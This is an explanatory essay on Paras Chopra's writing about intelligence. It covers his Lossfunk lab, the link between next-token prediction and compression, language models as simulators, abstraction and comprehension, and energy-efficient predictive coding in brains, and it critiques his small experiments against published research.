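# Paras Chopra on intelligence, prediction and curiosity

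## Who Paras Chopra is, and the ideas the essays assume

Paras Chopra is an Indian software entrepreneur who runs Lossfunk, an AI research lab in Bangalore, and writes about intelligence, startups, physics and other subjects on his blog, Inverted Passion. In 2009 he founded Wingify, a Delhi company whose main product, according to Inc42's *Everstone Acquires Bootstrapped SaaS Major Wingify For $200 Mn*, is a tool for A/B testing, which means showing different visitors two versions of a web page to see which works better. Wingify grew without outside investors to $50 million in annual recurring revenue, by Chopra's figure on the Lossfunk website. In January 2025 the private equity firm Everstone bought 80 percent of the company for $200 million, Asian Legal Business reported. Chopra calls this an exit, though Everstone Capital announced that he would remain a shareholder and keep a board seat.

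His plans for what to do next changed within the year. At the end of January 2025 he invited people to join him in making state-of-the-art AI models from India, in an X post republished on the site SuperX. Inc42's *Paras Chopra Plans Reasoning Model AI Lab After Leaving Wingfy* described a lab that would build reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and would seek support from the Indian government's AI mission. But the charter of Lossfunk, the lab he went on to set up, rules out building foundation models or products. In the charter, last updated in November 2025, Chopra likens Lossfunk to the Santa Fe Institute, an independent centre for the study of complex systems. He pays for the lab himself and does not intend to raise venture capital. This matters a little for reading the essays, because he is not selling a model.

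### What the lab wants to know

An earlier version of the Lossfunk website set out the lab's interests as questions. Those that bear on intelligence are roughly these:

- How can researchers model the dynamics of a brain, and what can they learn from its oddities, such as illusions and dreams?
- How do deep networks learn representations, their internal encodings of what they take in? Is the manifold hypothesis true, that real data such as photographs fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible data?
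- What is artificial general intelligence, and how could anyone create it?
- How could a model go on learning after its training ends, and how could it learn from fewer examples?
- Can mathematics describe novelty?
- Is the orthogonality thesis false? The thesis holds that a system of any level of intelligence could have more or less any goal.
- What is consciousness, and what can people learn about it from unconventional minds such as an ant colony?

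Lossfunk's current site groups the work under three broad headings: AI that adapts to a domain, creativity in artificial systems, and the biological foundations of intelligence. It defines intelligent systems as "those that achieve their goals successfully", including in situations they have not met before. This definition is based on results and leaves open how a system copes with the unfamiliar. Chopra's essays are mostly guesses about how it does so.

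### What Chopra writes, and how much weight it bears

The writing comes in several forms, which do not deserve equal trust.

Chopra's short argued posts are the best guide to what he himself believes. Inverted Passion's *LLM are universal simulators* presents language models as simulators of whatever a prompt describes, and Inverted Passion's *What bootstraps intelligence?* traces intelligence to abstraction. In each, Chopra argues from everyday examples for a few hundred words and offers no data. He calls the piece on abstraction "a musing", which is a reasonable description.

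Chopra's notes on books need more care, because most of the claims in them come from the books. On his blog's introductory page, for example, he summarizes the philosopher John Gray's thesis in *The Soul of the Marionette* that humanity has progressed in knowledge and technology but not in morality. That he shared it is evidence that it interests him and perhaps that he agrees with it, but not of much more.

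Chopra also keeps notes on quantum theory, consciousness, suffering and deep learning on a separate site he calls a knowledge garden. He warns readers at the top that the notes are raw and unedited, and that they should expect lapses of grammar and coherence. Some of the notes grow into essays. A claim that appears only in the notes is probably something he was trying out.

Chopra's small experiments at least contain evidence that readers can inspect. In one, described on Inverted Passion, he asked whether language models are getting funnier. He had six models write jokes around random pairs of words, and 62 people each rated 48 jokes without knowing which model had written which. Newer models did better. The rank correlation between how recent a model was and how often its jokes got at least a chuckle was 0.714, but with only six models, chance alone produces a correlation that high about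 one time in fifteen. The raters came from Chopra's social media following and from the lab. He also left out 183 people who quit partway, who had laughed at 3.7 percent of the jokes, compared with 10.6 percent for the online raters who finished. Chopra openly reports the dropouts and says that his results are probably an upper bound on how funny the models are. This quick experiment makes the idea worth pursuing but is too small to settle it.

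Chopra's posts on X are the least substantial material. One from 25 September 2025, which SuperX also reproduces, opens, "The human brain is a compression machine." Chopra then says that the mind combines similar days into a single memory, so anyone who wants a long life should live a varied one. He uses this view of the brain as a premise for advice about living and gives no argument for it.

Chopra also publishes interactive explainers, web pages with diagrams that the reader can play with. Chopra (2026) states in *Interactive Explainers* that he generates them using AI. One of them, *How Do LLMs Actually Work?*, closes with the thought that nobody truly understands a thing until they can predict it. That sentence could summarize Chopra's whole outlook, but a reader can't tell whether he or a model came up with it. On Inverted Passion, he advises young professionals to write the first draft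 themselves: "When you delegate writing, you delegate thinking". By that standard, the explainers are fair evidence of which topics interest him and how he likes to see them taught, but weak evidence of what he thinks.

### Predicting the next token

Several of the essays assume, without explaining why, that predicting text well and describing it briefly are the same skill.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able". The usual method of choosing tokens starts with single characters, merges the pair that most often appears side by side into a new token, and repeats this thousands of times, so that common words end up as one token and rare words as several.

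Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens of thousands. In Chopra's slides *How LLMs Actually Work*, a model reads "The cat sat on the" and assigns 42 percent to "mat", 24 percent to "floor", 12 percent to "table", and the rest to other tokens. In training, the model makes such predictions across trillions of tokens of existing text, so each prediction can be checked against the token that actually came next. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the next token is "mat", the penalty is about 0.10 when the model gave it 90 percent and 4.6 when the model gave it only 1 percent. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the penalty.

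The average penalty over a text of N tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token that actually appeared, p₂ the probability it gave to the next, and so on. The weights don't change after training. To generate text, the program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

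### Why better prediction is shorter description

Chopra's slides use natural logarithms. Multiplying the penalty by about 1.44 converts it to bits (logarithms to base 2), and the result is the number of binary digits needed to send that token to someone else.

Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same model. Before each token, both run it on the text so far and get identical probabilities, so they can build identical codebooks, with short codewords for likely tokens and long ones for unlikely tokens. The codewords cannot all be short. If 0 stands for one token, every other codeword has to begin with 1, or the receiver could not tell where one ends and the next begins. A one-bit codeword therefore uses up half of the possible bit strings, a two-bit codeword a quarter, and a three-bit codeword an eighth. The most efficient codebook gives each token a share of the strings equal to its probability,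 so a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits.

If a model gives three tokens in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, sending them takes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. Someone without a model, guessing blindly among eight equally likely options each time, needs 3 bits per token, or 9 in all. The three bits saved measure how much better the model predicted this text than blind guessing would. A model that is confident in the wrong token can lose that saving. If the model had given the third token a probability of only 1/64, that token would have taken 6 bits and the total would have been 9, the same as for blind guessing.

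Real probabilities are rarely such simple fractions. A method called arithmetic coding handles them by encoding a whole passage as one long number, whose length is within a couple of bits of the ideal total.

In the six-bit example the loss is 2 bits per token, as if the model had faced four equally likely options each time. That number of options, four, is the model's perplexity on the passage. Chopra (2025) wrote on the social network Bluesky that he was in love with perplexity as a measure of surprise. He reported that human writing had higher perplexity than AI writing in some quick experiments, roughly as one would expect, since a model writes by picking tokens it assigns high probability.

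Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, proved that no code that preserves the whole message can average fewer bits than the entropy of the source, which is the unpredictability left over even for someone who knows the true probabilities. A model's loss on real text therefore never falls to zero, but it approaches the entropy as the model's probabilities approach the true ones. The six-bit count also leaves out the model itself, which takes up gigabytes. The receiver needs the model to decode the message, so six bits are enough only for someone who already has it.

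The link between prediction and compression is mathematical, and nobody seriously disputes it, but people do dispute the further claim that a system that compresses well must understand what it compresses. Even Taskade's *compression and intelligence*, an encyclopedia-style entry from a software vendor with no reason to play the idea down, treats that claim as contested.

### Keeping everything and throwing things away

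The coding scheme just described is lossless, because the receiver gets back every token exactly. Zip files are lossless too. Lossy compression permanently discards some of the information. Conklin, in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, gives the example of a phone photo that would be 25 megabytes with every pixel recorded in full but is about 3 as a JPEG. The JPEG drops fine variations of colour that people hardly notice.

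What a lossy method should discard depends on what the result is for. Conklin, a postdoctoral fellow at Princeton, points out that an MP3 of a dog whistle would probably lose the whistle, because the format's designers made it for human hearing. Information theory has a framework for this choice, called the information bottleneck, in which one picks a target, keeps whatever helps to predict it, and discards the rest. Conklin also argues that discarding detail lets a system deal with new cases. Two slightly different recordings of a song may share almost no digits when a format keeps everything. If the format drops the detail that doesn't matter to a listener, the two end up close together, so whatever holds for one can carry over to the other.

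Language models involve both kinds of compression, which are easy to confuse. A model used as a codebook, as above, compresses a text without loss. The model's weights are a lossy compression of its training text, since tens of terabytes went in and the result is on the order of gigabytes. Chopra's slides quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who likes to think of a model as a one-terabyte zip file full of knowledge from the internet. The comparison conveys the scale well enough, but unlike a zip file, which returns its contents unchanged, a language model returns a plausible reconstruction that may be wrong in the details.

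Chopra's essays use both senses without distinguishing them. In the piece on universal simulators, he appeals to the cross-entropy loss, which counts every token. When he calls abstraction the bedrock of intelligence, he is talking about discarding information. Calling a thing an apple discards the position of every atom in it and keeps the little that will be useful next time. His remark about similar days merging into one memory is also about discarding information. An argument that is sound for one sense may not hold for the other. For example, a low cross-entropy loss shows that a model assigns good probabilities, but it does not by itself show that the model has picked out the features of the world that a person would call important.

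The essays mostly address questions within that gap. One is what a system has to know to predict well. On Inverted Passion, Chopra maintains that it has to infer the hidden causes behind the text, such as the fact that a ball thrown up comes down again. Another is what understanding adds if a system already predicts and acts successfully. A third is how a human brain does all that it does on about 20 watts, the figure in Chopra's slides. The last is what drives anyone or anything to discover something new, given that training scores a model only against existing text.

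## Prediction: language models as simulators

In a short 2026 post on Inverted Passion, Chopra argues that prediction produces something like intelligence. He complains that calling language models "just next token predictors" badly undersells them, and his argument has four steps. First, models plan ahead. Second, their training text includes weather forecasts, financial series, code and satellite pings as well as prose. Third, to predict all of that well, they have to infer the physics, or at least the dynamics, of each domain. Fourth, "universal simulators" is therefore a better name for them. The first step relies on a slip about how training works, although its conclusion is partly true. The argument depends most on the third step, which is also the weakest.

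### Planning ahead

Chopra thinks that models plan, on the grounds that the loss averages over all future tokens in the context window, the stretch of text a model handles at once. The loss does average over many tokens, but each penalty in that average depends only on the token right after the prediction.

Later tokens do influence earlier processing, by a less direct route. At each position the model computes long lists of numbers, its internal states. Attention, the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier parts of the text, lets predictions at later positions use the states from earlier ones. Suppose h_s is a state at position s, L_t is the penalty for the prediction made at position t, and L is the sum of all the penalties. Then the effect on L of a small change in h_s is

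∂L/∂h_s = ∂L_s/∂h_s + Σ_{t>s} ∂L_t/∂h_s

The first term covers the next token, and the sum covers all later tokens. Training reduces both, so a model can benefit from storing information at one position that only becomes useful ten tokens later. It doesn't have to do this, though. Information that helps predict the next token, such as the topic of the sentence, often also helps predict later ones, and from outside this can look like foresight.

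To tell the two apart, researchers have to look inside a model and interfere with it. Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote rhyming couplets. The model followed a line ending in "grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". The researchers found that internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted a feature for "green", the model wrote a different line that led up to "green".

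That is good evidence of planning, because changing the plan changed the line. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, and rhyming is hard to do well without thinking ahead. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also gone through further training after learning to predict text, so the result doesn't show that prediction alone taught it to plan.

### How much of the text is weather data

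The second step is easier to accept, because the web is full of machine output and developers deliberately add large amounts of code. But the proportions matter, because the loss is an average over all tokens. If weather records made up one token in 100,000, and understanding the monsoon reduced the loss on each of those tokens by two bits, the average loss would fall by only 0.00002 bits per token. Training would therefore do little to make the model use any of its capacity on the monsoon.

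Developers also filter what they collect. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) introduced C4, a cleaned copy of the web that kept only lines ending in a punctuation mark and dropped every page containing a curly bracket. These rules must have removed a good deal of log output and most code. Newer datasets treat code very differently, but Chopra's phrase "all texts on the internet" is still an exaggeration.

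### Causes and shortcuts

Chopra's third step is right in an ideal limit, because nobody can give better probabilities than someone who knows the process that generates the text. Actual training stops well short of that limit, and a model can always predict some things badly. For example, some web pages list passwords next to their hashes, which are scrambled versions that nobody can feasibly reverse. If the hash came first, a perfect predictor would have to work out the password from it. Real models instead have a high loss on the password's tokens.

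A model can also predict text well without modelling the world it describes. A table of typical rainfall by city and month would predict much of the weather text that Chopra thinks requires "a model of earth coordinates, sunlight patterns, monsoon cycles", and so would the rule that tomorrow will be much like today. In his example of a ball that comes down after someone throws it up, word counts alone would favour "came down" because it follows "went up" so often in English. A better test would be a story in which an astronaut throws the ball inside a space station, where the usual phrase is wrong.

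Simple word statistics account for much of what language models predict. An n-gram model predicts a word from how often it followed the preceding few words in a body of text. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares language models' probabilities with three simple quantities: how common a word is, its n-gram probability, and how closely its meaning relates to the context. Together these explain up to 98 percent of the variation in the probabilities, and more than half at every stage of training in the study. The paper also describes earlier work on a small GPT-2 model, whose probabilities first came to resemble word frequencies and then the statistics of longer and longer sequences. Language models are still more than n-gram models, and the unexplained variation may well contain the reasoning that people care about. But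 a model's loss could fall for quite a while through better word statistics before any physics is involved.

The most direct test of Chopra's claim uses physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet, which should be easy for a model that had learned Newton's law, but it did poorly. When they searched for the formula that best matched its answers, the result looked nothing like Newton's law and was different for each sample of solar systems.

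Work on the board game Othello provides evidence on the other side. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins, Bau and colleagues (2023) trained a small model only on lists of moves. They could read the position of the pieces from its internal states, and when they edited those states, the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the edited board. That is a world model in a fairly strong sense, an internal representation of a situation that a system can use to work out what happens next. Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello and found that their models tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. These models seem to have learned about as much of the board as predicting the next move required.

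Chopra has one good reply, which rests on his point that the training text is highly varied. Storing a separate table for every city, ball and planet takes more capacity than learning one general rule. The orbit model, by contrast, was trained only on orbits. The third step is therefore defensible if it claims that prediction rewards a model for finding causes wherever shortcuts fail often enough or use too much capacity. Experiments would have to show how often that happens in each domain.

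### Two meanings of "simulator"

The comparison with a simulator is older than Chopra's post. In September 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus published an essay called "Simulators" on the forum LessWrong. Chopra doesn't cite it, and the two writers could easily have chosen the word independently.

Janus compares a model such as GPT-3 to a law of nature. A physical law determines the next state of the world from the current one. The model takes a text and gives probabilities for the next token, a program picks one, and the longer text becomes the new state. The growing text is the simulation. Janus calls the characters in it simulacra and distinguishes them from the model, so the model can write a liar's lines without lying itself.

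On a careful reading, janus's version is about how to regard the model's output and includes almost nothing about what goes on inside the model. Chopra makes the stronger claim that models have to infer the real dynamics of weather or markets. His version is therefore easier to test, and the orbit experiment is evidence against it but not against janus's. Almost any system that produces one state after another qualifies as a simulator in janus's sense, including a chess program that plays out possible moves, so it is hard to say what the label rules out.

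The simulator idea has still been useful in practice. According to *preface to simulacra and simulators*, it helped janus work out how to prompt base models, which are trained only to predict the next token. One writes the start of a document that would naturally continue with the desired text. To get a proof, for instance, one might write the top of a textbook page rather than ask for help. A related idea, that the model defines many possible continuations at once, helped inspire Loom, janus's tool for generating several branches of a text and choosing which to extend.

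Both versions fit base models best. McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, accepts the old label for base models but thinks it incomplete for the models people use, for a reason that Chopra's post leaves out. After the first stage of training, developers now typically give a model tasks with checkable outcomes. The model tries various solutions, and training makes every token of a successful attempt more likely, instead of matching an existing text. This gives a model a much more direct reason to plan than the one Chopra offers, but it also weakens the case for his preferred name, because training now favors tokens that solve the problem, whether or not any document would have continued that way. Biddulph (2026), in *A human simulator is a minimal example of a capable, aligned AI*, is suitably careful in describing a pre-trained model as an approximate simulator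 of people, which he expects to need some extra training before it can robustly simulate any one of them.

The word "universal" also needs some care. The developer Simon Willison has described a project in which Drew Breunig built a working emulator of the Nintendo Entertainment System's processor into the weights of a small Qwen model. It runs Super Mario Bros, very slowly, so a language model's weights can hold an exact simulator. But Breunig put it there by design, so we can infer little from the project about whether a model would ever learn one from text.

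### A model that imitates an older model

In *Modern LLMs have tiny GPTs hidden inside them*, Chopra (2026) ran experiments to look for a case in which one language model simulates another. He took the hypothesis from a series of LessWrong posts. The web now contains so much text by language models that a model trained on it would predict better if it had learned how earlier models write.

Chopra calls the study "quick-and-dirty". It used two models, GPT-2 medium, from 2019, and the base version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. He took 12 headlines from 18 September 2026, too recent for either model to have memorised the stories. GPT-2 wrote the first 96, 256 or 512 tokens of an article under each headline. GPT-2 and Qwen then each continued that opening for 32, 64 or 128 tokens, Qwen without access to GPT-2's continuation. Qwen also wrote its own article from the headline alone. On several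 measures of overlap, Qwen's continuation was closer to GPT-2's than to the passage at the same position in Qwen's own article.

This comparison has a serious flaw. Qwen's continuation and GPT-2's follow the same opening, while Qwen's own article shares only the headline with them. Two writers continuing the same half-finished paragraph will share names, topics and phrases even if neither has read the other. In the example Chopra uses to explain the method, however, Qwen's continuation seems closer to Qwen's own article. GPT-2's article about a town that votes on its bus timetable breaks off at "so the", and GPT-2 continues with "bus is always there". Qwen continues with an online poll, whose result the town announces at 9pm and shows on electronic signs at the stops. Qwen's own article also has a 9pm announcement and electronic displays at bus stops.

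A second test avoids this problem but supports a weaker conclusion. Chopra added "Year: 20" to the end of complete articles and had Qwen fill in the rest of the date. It gave earlier years for GPT-2's articles than for its own. Some articles mentioned a year that Qwen might have copied, but the difference remained after he removed those articles. Qwen can apparently identify GPT-2's text as coming from an earlier period. However, GPT-2 learned from web pages written before 2019, so Qwen might be detecting the style of old web pages without using any information about GPT-2 itself.

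One of his examples is more suggestive. The opening of GPT-2's article described a study of 42 students with ADHD and stopped just as it reached the control group. In GPT-2's own continuation, the children with ADHD had better IQ scores and fewer behavioural problems. Qwen, which hadn't seen this continuation, also had them outperform the control group, on every task. A sensible article would be unlikely to report that, so perhaps Qwen had detected that this one was not sensible. But a single match is weak evidence when there are only two groups to choose between. A fairer experiment would give Qwen openings by several old models and check whether each continuation is closest to the model that wrote the opening. The claim in the title is far stronger than 12 headlines can support.

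### A simulated computer

Chopra has also used a language model as a simulator in an experiment with AI agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. He didn't want to give the agents access to the real internet, so he had a second model invent the result of every command, web search, email and bitcoin transaction, as he explains on Inverted Passion. These results had to stay consistent, so that a file an agent had written would still be there later with the same contents. He found the first model he tried, GLM 5.3 Flash, "inconsistent and brittle", but thought GPT 5.6 Terra High did a pretty good job.

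He reports no scores but gives a sample of the simulator's output. When an agent asked for a list of files in its home directory, the simulator's answer included a 220-byte logout script and an 807-byte profile file. Those files have the same sizes in a new account on Ubuntu, a common version of Linux. Chopra had given the simulator no command line or internet access, so it was reproducing what a system's output looks like without running the system. His two models also differed in their ability to do this. If next-token training were enough to simulate a computer, both should have managed it.

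### An essay Lossfunk set its applicants

When Chopra was recruiting for a research programme at Lossfunk, applicants had to read two documents and say what they agreed and disagreed with. One applicant published their answer as *Thoughts on AGI Essays*. The applicant calls the first document "Suchir's Essay" and responds to it point by point. Those points match the headings of an unfinished draft from 2024, a public Google document whose author joined OpenAI in 2020. The second document was an argument that human and social obstacles will slow AI's effects. Because applicants were asked for disagreement as well as agreement, the choice of the first essay shows only that Lossfunk thought it worth arguing about, not that Lossfunk endorsed it.

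Suchir defines intelligence as data efficiency, meaning how fast a system's abilities improve with each additional piece of data, regardless of how able it already is. He treats this as the same thing as generalisation, and says that generalisation results from compression. The draft never reaches its promised explanation, but there is a standard way to make the idea exact. Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models and update them in the same way after every token. The sender doesn't have to transmit the finished model, so the total length of the message is the sum of the penalties along the way. Now suppose two models both start at 8 bits per token and end at 2, over a text of 1,000 tokens. One drops to 2 bits after 100 tokens, for a total of 2,600 bits. The other takes 900 tokens to get there, for a total of 7,400. They end up equally good at prediction, but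 the faster learner's message is about a third as long as the slower one's.

Suchir thinks current methods do badly by this standard. He ranks memorising systems such as n-gram models lowest, deep networks two levels above them, and the human brain one level above deep networks. He thinks neither scale nor reinforcement learning will close the gap, and guesses that a method at the brain's level would need far more computation per token. The applicant had the opposite hunch about computation, but said there was no evidence for it. The applicant at first agreed with Suchir about scale, but by December 2025 had "a more nuanced take".

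One of Suchir's thought experiments targets the weak point in Chopra's argument. He imagines an internet with 10^(10^10) tokens, where the real one has roughly 10^13. An n-gram model trained on all that text might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad because nearly everything would already be in its tables. It would predict very well without inferring anything. So having to predict well from too little data is what forces a model to look for causes. Real models are in that position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible passages of 20 tokens, so most passages of that length are new, and a table of past text has no entry for them.

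## Abstraction, comprehension and the economy of the brain

Scarce data is one reason for a system to look for general rules. In *What bootstraps intelligence?*, a post on Inverted Passion from about September 2024, Chopra suggests that the need to talk to other people is another. Full descriptions take too much time and energy, so people use labels such as "apple". A label has to be short, but not so short that a listener mishears or misunderstands it. Many labels could work, and Chopra thinks the useful ones prevail. In his view, people share them because their listeners carry copies of the same genes, so intelligence may have started with a drive to help those copies survive.

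Communication is probably a better explanation of why people share abstractions than of why abstractions exist. A frog that snaps at any small, dark, moving thing ignores nearly everything else about a fly, and it doesn't do this to communicate. Chopra himself says that we form abstractions when we notice features we expect to meet again, which we can do without communicating.

His example from arithmetic is also slightly wrong. He asks why Arabic numerals beat the alternatives, and answers that ten fingers make base 10 easier to count in than base 9. But Roman numerals count in tens too. The big advantage of Arabic numerals is place value, which makes long multiplication on paper practical. That is still a kind of usefulness, so his general point holds.

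The step about genes works best for close relatives. In the standard rule, helping a relative spreads if r × b > c, where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit and c is the cost. For first cousins r is 1/8, so the benefit has to be more than eight times the cost. Telling a cousin which berries are poisonous easily meets this condition. Between strangers r is close to zero, so helping needs another explanation, such as the expectation of a favour in return.

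Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, offer a more careful relative of Chopra's argument. Limited memory already favours compact models of the world, they say, but it doesn't explain why people want a few principles that a teacher can explain in one sitting. They trace that to two social needs, proving to others that one is competent and passing the competence on. In their notation, a learner looks for the model M that minimises

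L(D|M) + λL(M)

L(M) is the length of the model in bits, L(D|M) is the number of bits needed to describe the data given the model, and λ is the weight on simplicity. Suppose a simple model takes 100 bits and leaves 1,000 bits of data unexplained, while a complicated one takes 900 and leaves 400. With λ = 1, the simple model has the lower total, 1,100 against 1,300. With λ = 0.5, the complicated model has the lower total, 850 against 1,050. The need to teach and to earn trust pushes people towards the simple model.

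Chopra ends his post by saying that almost all designs for artificial general intelligence leave out replication, survival, energy and communication between agents. Queloz and Beckmann argue that a network that only has to predict accurately will tend towards "opaque understanding", which works but is too complicated to explain. Leaving out the need to communicate may therefore have more effect on whether people can follow what machines do than on whether machines become intelligent.

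### Dennett's route from copying to reasons

Inverted Passion's *How mind bootstraps itself* consists of Chopra's notes on *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Its central idea is competence without comprehension, which means that behaviour can work without the agent understanding why, as is usually the case in nature. For example, there are good reasons for the shape of a bird's intricate nest, but perhaps no bird ever had them in mind. Dennett calls such reasons free-floating. The nest has its shape because natural selection removed the birds that built worse ones.

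He sorts creatures into four kinds. A frozen pond shows the difference:

- A Darwinian creature has behaviour fixed by its genes. It keeps off thin ice only if its ancestors evolved to.
- A Skinnerian creature tries things and repeats what works. It falls through once and avoids ice afterwards, if it survives.
- A Popperian creature tries things in its head first. It imagines falling through and walks around.
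- A Gregorian creature uses thinking tools, such as words and numbers, and improves them. It drills a hole, measures the ice and tells others what thickness is safe.

Dennett's story of how humans reached the last stage begins with an instinct to copy elders or successful members of the group. Copying lets a group settle on shared signals and spreads discoveries much faster than genes can. Brains then evolve to pick up language and culture more easily. None of this requires anyone to understand anything. But once there are shared signals, people can gain by lying, so listeners start to ask for reasons, and speakers need some idea of why they do what they do. Chopra adds that people who spend their days answering questions are close to asking themselves questions.

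The story is plausible, though no direct evidence of early conversations survives. Its weak point is that a good excuse doesn't have to be true, and persuading a listener requires a model of the listener more than a model of the action. The pressure produces real understanding only where listeners can check what they hear, for instance by going to look at the ice. Chopra's two posts also give people opposite motives, generosity towards those who share their genes in one and suspicion of liars in the other, though both could have played a part.

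### Testing language models for comprehension

In his notes, Chopra defines understanding a topic as representing it in a way that lets one explore or manipulate it. He suggests looking for behaviour that adjusts to context and grows more sophisticated over repeated encounters, and for a world model in which the agent can try out actions in its imagination. He says comprehension should ultimately lead to success. He adds that language models may be modern examples of competence without comprehension, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, slowly shapes the model's parts much as evolution does.

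Current models adjust to context. They can learn an invented notation from a few examples in a prompt. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), they have substantial "functional understanding" in bounded domains, including systematic generalisation and multi-step reasoning.

Language models do less well at building on repeated encounters. A model can improve within a conversation, but its weights stay the same, so the next conversation starts from the same place unless someone has saved notes for it.

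The evidence on world models is mixed, as the Othello and planetary-orbit experiments showed. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) collects more of it, including an internal feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in descriptions in several languages. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the bridge. The feature therefore affects what the model does, which is good evidence of something like a concept, though a concept is much less than a world model.

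Another case is "grokking", in which a network that has seemingly only memorised its training examples suddenly starts getting new ones right, typically while its internal complexity falls. The network seems to have replaced a table of memorised answers with a rule. But Beckmann and Queloz also find that shallow tricks survive alongside the better mechanisms, so a model may understand one task and rely on tricks for another.

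Success is a poor test of comprehension, because the bird succeeds without it. A better test is to change the problem until a memorised routine would fail, then look at the mistakes. Queloz and Beckmann expect the mistakes of someone who understands a subject to follow a pattern that reflects the limits of their model of it, and the mistakes of someone who doesn't to be erratic. A single test is weak evidence either way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a base model that can't answer a psychological test in the required format but may still assign higher probability to the right answer.

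Chopra's note about competence without comprehension is hard to reconcile with his later claim that models are universal simulators. If a model has inferred how the monsoon works and can run it forward, it has something to explore, which is how he defines understanding. He may have changed his mind, but one can also hold both views, because a flight simulator contains good aerodynamics without being a pilot. A Popperian creature has to use its simulation to choose what to do, whereas a base model may have only the simulation. Models that compare several approaches before they answer also do some of the choosing, so the note applies less well to them.

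The comparison with evolution does little to support the note's argument. Evolution is a mindless process, yet it produced people who understand things. The mindlessness of gradient descent therefore doesn't settle whether the models it produces understand anything.

### Sending only what is surprising

Inverted Passion's *Brain optimizes for bits per ATP* summarises *Principles of Neural Design*, a 2015 book by Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin. The book's central claim, in Chopra's summary, is that brains maximise the information they get per molecule of ATP, which cells use as energy, because evolution eliminates wasteful designs. This suggests another source of abstraction, though Chopra doesn't connect it with his earlier post. Signals within a brain also use energy, so a brain saves energy when one part sends another a summary, an explanation that would apply to the frog.

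The post links to an interactive explainer, *Your brain runs on a light bulb*, which begins with the eye. The retina has about 100 million light receptors, but only about 1 million fibres connect it to the brain. Many of its output cells compare the brightness of a small central patch with the average brightness of the ring around it. In a uniform blue sky, the centre and ring might both measure 80, so the difference is zero. At the edge of a cloud, the centre might measure 80 and the ring 50, and the cell responds to the difference of 30. The ring's average serves as a prediction of the centre's brightness, and the fibre carries mainly the error in that prediction.

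The explainer calls the step from 100 million cells to 1 million a hundredfold compression, but the ratio of bits could be quite different. Some of the reduction also has nothing to do with prediction, because many receptors towards the edge of vision share a fibre, and the fine detail is permanently lost. The chapter *Why a Bigger Brain?* in *Principles of Neural Design* puts the eye's total output at about 10 megabits per second, or 10 bits per second for each fibre.

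Predictive coding extends this idea to the whole brain. According to the theory, higher areas model the causes of the input and suppress the parts they predict, so mostly the unexpected parts get through. The retina's subtraction is a crude version because it doesn't model causes. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) cites studies that found neurons encoding predictions or prediction errors in visual and auditory cortex.

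Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, tested whether saving energy is enough to produce such a system. They showed small networks images of handwritten digits in counting order, and trained them only to keep down the total input to each unit, a stand-in for the energy used by signals. Without being trained to predict, the networks learned to send inhibition in the shape of the next digit, and some units specialised in predictions and others in errors. When the researchers disabled the prediction units, the networks' predictions no longer improved as a sequence went on.

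The result depended on which uses of energy the researchers counted. Networks penalised only for their output used broad, imprecise inhibition, which took a lot of energy to send. The digits also always came in the same order, which makes prediction unusually useful. Still, the experiment decently supports the link Chopra takes from the book.

The explainer is wrong to extend the idea to language models, which it describes as predicting the next token and keeping "only the residual surprise". A running model processes each token in full, and a standard model uses as much computation on a predictable token as on a surprising one. The prediction error exists during training, where it guides changes to the weights. In predictive coding, by contrast, the error is the signal that travels onward, and good predictions save energy immediately. The comparison holds when someone uses a language model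 to compress a file, since predictable tokens then need fewer bits.

Brains and language models resemble each other in how they respond to text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that the strongest models can account for nearly all the explainable variation in some recordings of brain responses to sentences. It also cites a caution from the researchers Antonello and Huth, who think the match doesn't have to mean that the brain uses predictive coding, since training a model to guess the next word could produce it as a side effect. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) examined whether models and brains process language in the same order. If shared prediction explained the match, it should be weaker for surprising words, but the study found no significant difference.

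### Few spikes and short wires

Neurons communicate over distance by spikes, brief electrical pulses that are expensive to produce. Rare spikes carry more information each. Divide time into slots, and let p be the probability that a cell fires in any one slot. If the slots are independent and there is no noise, then

bits per spike = [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] / p

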